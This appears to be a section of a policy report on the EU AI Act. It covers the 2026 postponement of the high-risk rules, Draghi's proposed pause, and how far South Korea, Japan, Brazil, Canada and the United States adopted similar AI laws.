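A delay can also have lasting effects, because the Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Each month of delay therefore adds systems that may never have to comply. For example, a tool for screening job applicants that goes on sale in early 2027 would have had to meet the high-risk requirements under the original timetable. If the rules start in late 2027 instead, the tool might never have to meet them unless it is substantially redesigned.

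Another objection was that a pause would penalise companies that had prepared on time. They had already hired compliance staff and documented their systems, while competitors that waited would save money. Most of this work would still be useful if the duties were only postponed, but some would be wasted if the EU then changed them. The effect on later laws may matter more, because companies that see the EU move one deadline have less reason to prepare for the next.

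The EU's credibility was at stake for the same reason. The Trump administration was also threatening tariffs over laws that affected American technology companies, so a delay could look like a concession. But enforcing rules before companies can follow them does not make a regulator look credible either. For high-risk systems, where the standards were clearly late, the case for a limited delay seems stronger, though the exemption for existing systems makes the delay more harmful than it first appears.

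### Draghi's call for a narrower pause

Draghi took a position between the two camps in *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), a speech on 16 September marking a year since his report. He asked the EU to pause only the high-risk stage, "until we better understand the drawbacks", which was half of what the chief executives had requested in July. The first rules, including the bans, had in his view "landed without major complications", and the code of practice and the Commission's guidelines had clarified what developers of general-purpose models had to do.

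Draghi's condition for ending the pause is hard to meet because nobody can observe how the high-risk rules affect innovation until they apply. More time would help companies obtain standards and estimate their costs, but taken literally, the condition could justify postponing the rules indefinitely. He did not say how long the pause should last or what evidence would be enough to end it.

Draghi also went further than his report in some respects. He called for a "radical simplification" of the GDPR, citing the estimate that it had raised the cost of data by about 20% for EU firms. He also wanted regulators to judge AI models after release, by their actual capabilities and demonstrated risks. As the Brussels think tank Bruegel points out, American regulators tend to intervene only after evidence of harm emerges, whereas EU digital laws impose limits beforehand. Applying the American approach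 to high-risk systems would be a much larger change than a pause, because the Act's main requirements for those systems apply before they are sold.

As in the report, regulation was only one of Draghi's subjects in the speech. In the part about technology, he also asked for a single set of company rules across the EU, more money for start-ups and faster use of AI in industry. He spent much of the rest on energy prices, public procurement and joint borrowing.

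### What the 2026 law postponed

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which included the delay that its spokesperson had ruled out in July. The high-risk rules would apply to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other adequate guidance existed, and to AI in regulated products twelve months after. If the Commission never gave that confirmation, the rules would still apply on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The Commission also proposed extending some of the Act's relief for small firms to companies with up to 750 employees, and changing the GDPR in a separate bill.

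Parliament and the Council adopted the AI amendment in July 2026, weeks before the rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply. They dropped the link to the standards and made the two final dates fixed. This gives companies a definite date to plan for, which the Commission's version did not. But the rules cannot start sooner if the standards are ready early, and companies could face the same problem again if the standards are still missing in December 2027.

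The table compares the new dates with the two-year pause the chief executives requested. It assumes they wanted the pause to cover AI in regulated products too, although their letter mentioned only the August 2026 deadline for high-risk systems.

| Duties | Original start | With a two-year pause | Under the 2026 law | Delay enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | August 2028 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
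| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | August 2029 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | August 2027 | 2 August 2025 | None |

Companies got two-thirds of the delay they wanted for stand-alone systems and half of it for products. The duties for general-purpose models started on time, and the Commission's power to fine their developers took effect on 2 August 2026, as the original Act had provided. The result is closer to Draghi's proposal than to the July letter, although legislators set a fixed end date for the delay instead of making its end depend on a condition, as Draghi had proposed.

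The amendment also made the Act stricter in one area, although opponents of reopening it had expected legislators to use the opportunity to remove protections. It added prohibitions on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

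## Whether other countries copied the AI Act

When the Council gave the AI Act its final approval in May 2024, it said the law "can set a global standard", as Crum (2025) noted in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*. Whether other countries followed mattered for innovation because similar rules abroad would reduce a disadvantage for European start-ups. These companies usually sell at home first, so they meet the Act's costs while they are small, whereas a start-up in Seoul or Denver can put off those costs until it enters the EU market.

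### How EU rules spread

Bradford named this kind of influence the "Brussels effect" in 2012, and it takes two forms. Brookings' 2022 analysis *The EU AI Act will have global impact* illustrates both with privacy law. In an example of the de facto effect, many websites outside Europe began asking all visitors for consent to use their data, because one procedure was simpler than two. The de jure effect occurs when other countries pass similar laws, partly because multinational companies that already follow the EU's rules oppose conflicting ones elsewhere.

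*Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) sets out the five conditions of Bradford's theory. The EU market must be too valuable to abandon, and the EU must have regulators capable of enforcing its rules. Those rules must be strict enough that a company following them also satisfies most other countries' laws. Companies must be unable to avoid the rules by moving, which is why rules that protect consumers spread more easily than rules on capital. It must also be impractical to make a separate version of the product for Europe.

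AI often fails the last condition because companies can offer different versions in different regions. Brookings predicted that a manufacturer of medical devices would probably build all of them to the EU's requirements, because running two production lines is expensive. LinkedIn's recommendation systems are also hard to divide, because they learn from one worldwide network of users. But a company that builds a separate hiring model for each customer could follow the Act in Germany and ignore it in Texas. Even general-purpose models can be divided by region, as Meta showed when it withheld its multimodal models from companies based in the EU.

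The GDPR also gave governments a reason to copy it. It restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU, but data can flow freely to a country whose protection the Commission considers "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. One study linked these "adequacy decisions" to an increase in digital trade of up to 14%, according to ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*. Japan adopted extra rules for European data to obtain an adequacy decision. Brazil, which had passed a GDPR-style law in 2018, received one in January 2026. A country that copies the AI Act gets no comparable reward. A Korean company that sells hiring software in the EU must meet the Act's requirements even if Korea has the same rules.

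### South Korea, Japan, Brazil and Canada

All four countries worked on AI laws while the EU was negotiating or introducing its own.

| Country | Risk categories | Binding duties on companies | Highest fine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | "High-impact" uses; separate rules for generative AI and very large models; no bans | Yes | ₩30 million (about €21,000) | In force since January 2026, with most fines deferred for at least a year |
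| Japan | None | Only a general duty to cooperate with government measures | None | In force since 2025 |
| Brazil | Excessive risk (banned) and high risk | Yes | R$50 million per violation | Passed by the Senate in December 2024; still before the lower house at the end of 2025 |
| Canada | "High-impact" systems | Yes | C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Lapsed in January 2025 |

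South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, borrowed the EU's method of listing sensitive uses. Its high-impact areas include hiring, credit, medical devices and the assessment of school pupils. A company must decide before launch whether its system is high-impact. Jeong (2026), in *The Unfamiliar Name "High-Impact AI"*, explains the test with two hiring tools. Software that corrects typing errors in CVs only assists the recruiter, but software that ranks applicants largely decides who is rejected. A manager who simply approves the ranking does not change that. Companies with high-impact systems must manage the risks, be able to explain results, protect users and provide human supervision.

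Korea left out the EU's bans and its formal conformity assessment. Its rules for the largest models start at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold and the same figure as in President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The science ministry describes its approach as "minimum regulation", according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, and during the grace period it will generally investigate only serious cases, such as loss of life.

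South Korea deferred fines under its AI Act to achieve an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", according to ministry documents that Min described in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. Min, a privacy lawyer, called the result "largely an empty shell". That seems a little too harsh because, as Jeong points out, the government deferred the penalties but not the duties. A customer or business partner can still ask a company to show that it complies.

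Korean businesses objected to the law even though its fines were small. In October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries asked for 19 changes. It objected, for example, that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as a service for customers (Park, 2026, *Regulating Even In-House AI?*). The government was already rewriting its guidance on which systems are high-impact and planned to publish it by mid-2027 at the latest (Seoul Shinmun, 2026, *"No Room to Slow AI"*). Legislators introduced nine amendments between 22 June and 3 August. Some would add security duties, and others would relax the labelling of AI-generated content (Ahn, 2026, *From Managing High-Risk AI to Easing Labels*). Companies in Europe made similar complaints about unclear duties, so the size of the fines is probably not the main reason for these complaints.

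Japan took almost nothing from the EU. Its AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, set up a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and required the government to write a national AI plan. Officials can investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but the law gives them no power to fine anyone. Existing laws on privacy, copyright and product safety still apply. The government said it wanted Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. It worried that Japan was behind in both, but acknowledged that many people were anxious about the technology. Supporters of the AI Act cited the same anxiety as a reason for binding rules, while Japan's government expected guidance and existing law to be enough.

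Brazil's bill 2338/2023 is much closer to the European model. It would ban some uses, require impact assessments for high-risk systems and impose substantial fines. It also goes further than the AI Act in some respects, giving people affected by AI broader rights to contest decisions and authors a right to be paid when developers train models on their work. Its explanatory statement argued that protecting rights was compatible with developing the economy and that clear rules would give innovators legal certainty, a position close to Bradford's. Other senators warned that the bill would hold Brazilian companies back. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported that industry pressure had weakened some of the high-risk provisions before the Senate vote.

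Canada's government proposed its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. The proposal resembled the AI Act in putting its main duties on high-impact systems, but it contained no list of banned uses and left ministers to define "high-impact" later. Critics complained that Parliament could not judge a law whose scope was unknown. In late 2023 the government proposed amendments that brought it closer to the AI Act by naming the covered uses and adding duties for general-purpose systems. The bill had been stuck in committee for more than a year when Parliament's session ended on 6 January 2025, and it lapsed with all other unfinished government legislation, so fear of losing innovation did not by itself cause its failure. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister that May, said the country had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation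 and should concentrate on the economic benefits.

### The United States

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI. Almada notes that American lawyers saw the EU's influence in it. Like the AI Act, it covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. But it dealt mainly with discrimination and did not require a conformity assessment before sale. Developers and the organisations using their systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and those organisations would also have had to assess each system's impact.

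Governor Jared Polis signed the law but wrote that he was concerned about its effect on the technology industry, and he asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They postponed it from February to June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law that starts in January 2027, so the American law most like the AI Act never took effect. The new version drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. It mostly requires companies to tell people when software has influenced an important decision about them and to give them a way to challenge the result.

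The US federal government opposed such laws abroad and at home. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". His European examples were the Digital Services Act and the GDPR, which he said burdened small firms with endless compliance costs. He also objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, so he was defending a trade interest as well as arguing about innovation in general. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the summit's closing statement, which all EU member states and China supported, according to Crum.

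Later that month President Trump told officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and rules that harmed American companies. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had overseen the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, from entering the country. That month Trump also signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and criticised Colorado's by name. Morgan Lewis' *The New Rules of AI* (2025) describes the order as a major shift towards a single national policy on AI. Congress had been less willing to override the states, and in July the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing their AI laws.

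A government that copied EU digital rules in 2025 therefore risked American retaliation. That risk may have discouraged some countries, but it does not explain the main choices in South Korea or Canada. Before Trump took office, Korea's parliament had already passed its law, with the low fines, and Canada's bill had lapsed.

### How much other countries borrowed

CEPA concluded that the AI Act was "inspiring few others". It found that Peru had passed a law classifying AI by risk and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill had in fact already died by then. Kazakhstan and Vietnam have since adopted AI laws with risk categories, both in late 2025. CEPA's broader claim still holds for the large economies outside Europe, none of which has put a close copy of the Act into force.

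CEPA attributed this to the Act's complexity, its timing and the costs it imposes before a product goes on sale. The lack of any reward for copying it seems at least as important, since dozens of countries imitated the GDPR, which is also complex and expensive. The EU may also have made the Act less attractive to copy by postponing its high-risk rules, as Funcas, a Spanish research foundation, argued in *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026).

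However, counting copies misses most of the EU's influence. Korea borrowed the idea of sensitive uses but not the large fines, and Brazil borrowed the risk categories and strengthened individual rights. Crum expects regulators to keep copying selectively from one another and to learn from the results, with the EU as one of several participants. Almada adds that governments draw on common sources, which makes influence hard to trace. The AI Act's definition of an AI system, for instance, comes largely from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, so a country that uses similar wording has not necessarily copied the EU. Selective borrowing fits the four cases better than the view that the Act became a global standard or the view that it failed to spread.

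The Japanese and Korean cases offer only limited evidence about how regulation affects innovation. Both governments avoided heavier rules because they believed such rules would slow AI down, but their decisions don't show that they were right. Neither law has applied long enough to compare its results with Europe's.

Some critics think wider copying of the Act would have done harm, but for opposite reasons. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, worry that it would spread weak protection. The Act follows product safety law in measuring risk by how likely and how severe an injury is. That works for a faulty lift but poorly for discrimination or small intrusions that add up. ITIF, whose Center for Data Innovation published the €31 billion estimate, believes EU-style rules are too burdensome for poorer countries.

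ITIF's best evidence is about whether governments can enforce such laws. Kenya's data protection authority, created under a law modelled on the GDPR, reported that it lacked 76% of the resources it needed. Cape Verde's authority approved more than 1,300 international data transfers in 2022 and fined nobody. An authority in this position adds paperwork but protects few people, and a law modelled on the AI Act would demand more of it, including staff who can evaluate technical documentation. Local companies may not benefit from the compliance business either. After Brazil adopted its privacy law, the number of Western firms selling privacy technology there rose from none to 17, compared with four Brazilian ones.

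The economic figures are much less convincing. ITIF cites a study that found restrictions on data lowered South Africa's output by 9.1% between 2013 and 2018. But the GDPR applied only from May 2018, and South Africa's data protection law only from 2020, so copying the GDPR cannot have caused the loss. ITIF has no comparable figures for AI laws. It also calls the spread of EU rules coercive, yet reports that India and South Africa chose not to copy the AI Act.

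### Companies that cite the AI Act

The AI Act could have a strong de facto effect on companies outside the EU even if few governments copied it. In 2026 the Thomson Reuters Foundation reported that 47% of the companies citing the Act in their public documents were headquartered outside the EU. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, took this as a sign that it was too soon to dismiss the effect.

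The percentage sounds large because it leaves out the companies that cite nothing. The foundation and UNESCO examined 2,972 companies for *Responsible AI in practice* (2026). Only 13% of them said they followed any AI governance framework, and 53% of that group named the AI Act. This gives the following approximate numbers:

- companies citing any framework: 2,972 × 0.13 ≈ 386
- companies citing the AI Act: 386 × 0.53 ≈ 205
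- those based outside the EU: 205 × 0.47 ≈ 96

About 3% of the whole sample were non-EU companies that cited the Act. The sample included 676 companies from Europe outside the United Kingdom, so at most 676 were from the EU. At least 16% of the EU companies therefore cited the Act, compared with about 4% of the others. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports that 35% of the non-EU companies that cited the Act were American, which is only about 34 firms.

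Hajdari also wrote that these non-EU companies had no legal obligation to follow the Act. This is probably wrong for many of them, since the same article explains that the Act covers foreign companies whose AI systems people use in the EU. An American software company that complies for its European customers is obeying the law on those sales. Its compliance shows a Brussels effect only if it also gives customers in Texas the same protections, and a reference to the Act in an annual report does not show whether it does.

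A company's citation of the Act also does not show that it complies with the Act anywhere. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO used a language model to extract statements from the companies' own documents, and analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample. Companies could also review their entries. This method can establish what a company says about itself but not whether its controls work. The sample contained little evidence of working controls. Of the companies covered, 12.4% reported a policy on human oversight of AI, and 2.7% reported a formal register of their AI models. The Act's high-risk duties had not yet started, so many companies could cite the law without having to give a regulator evidence of compliance.
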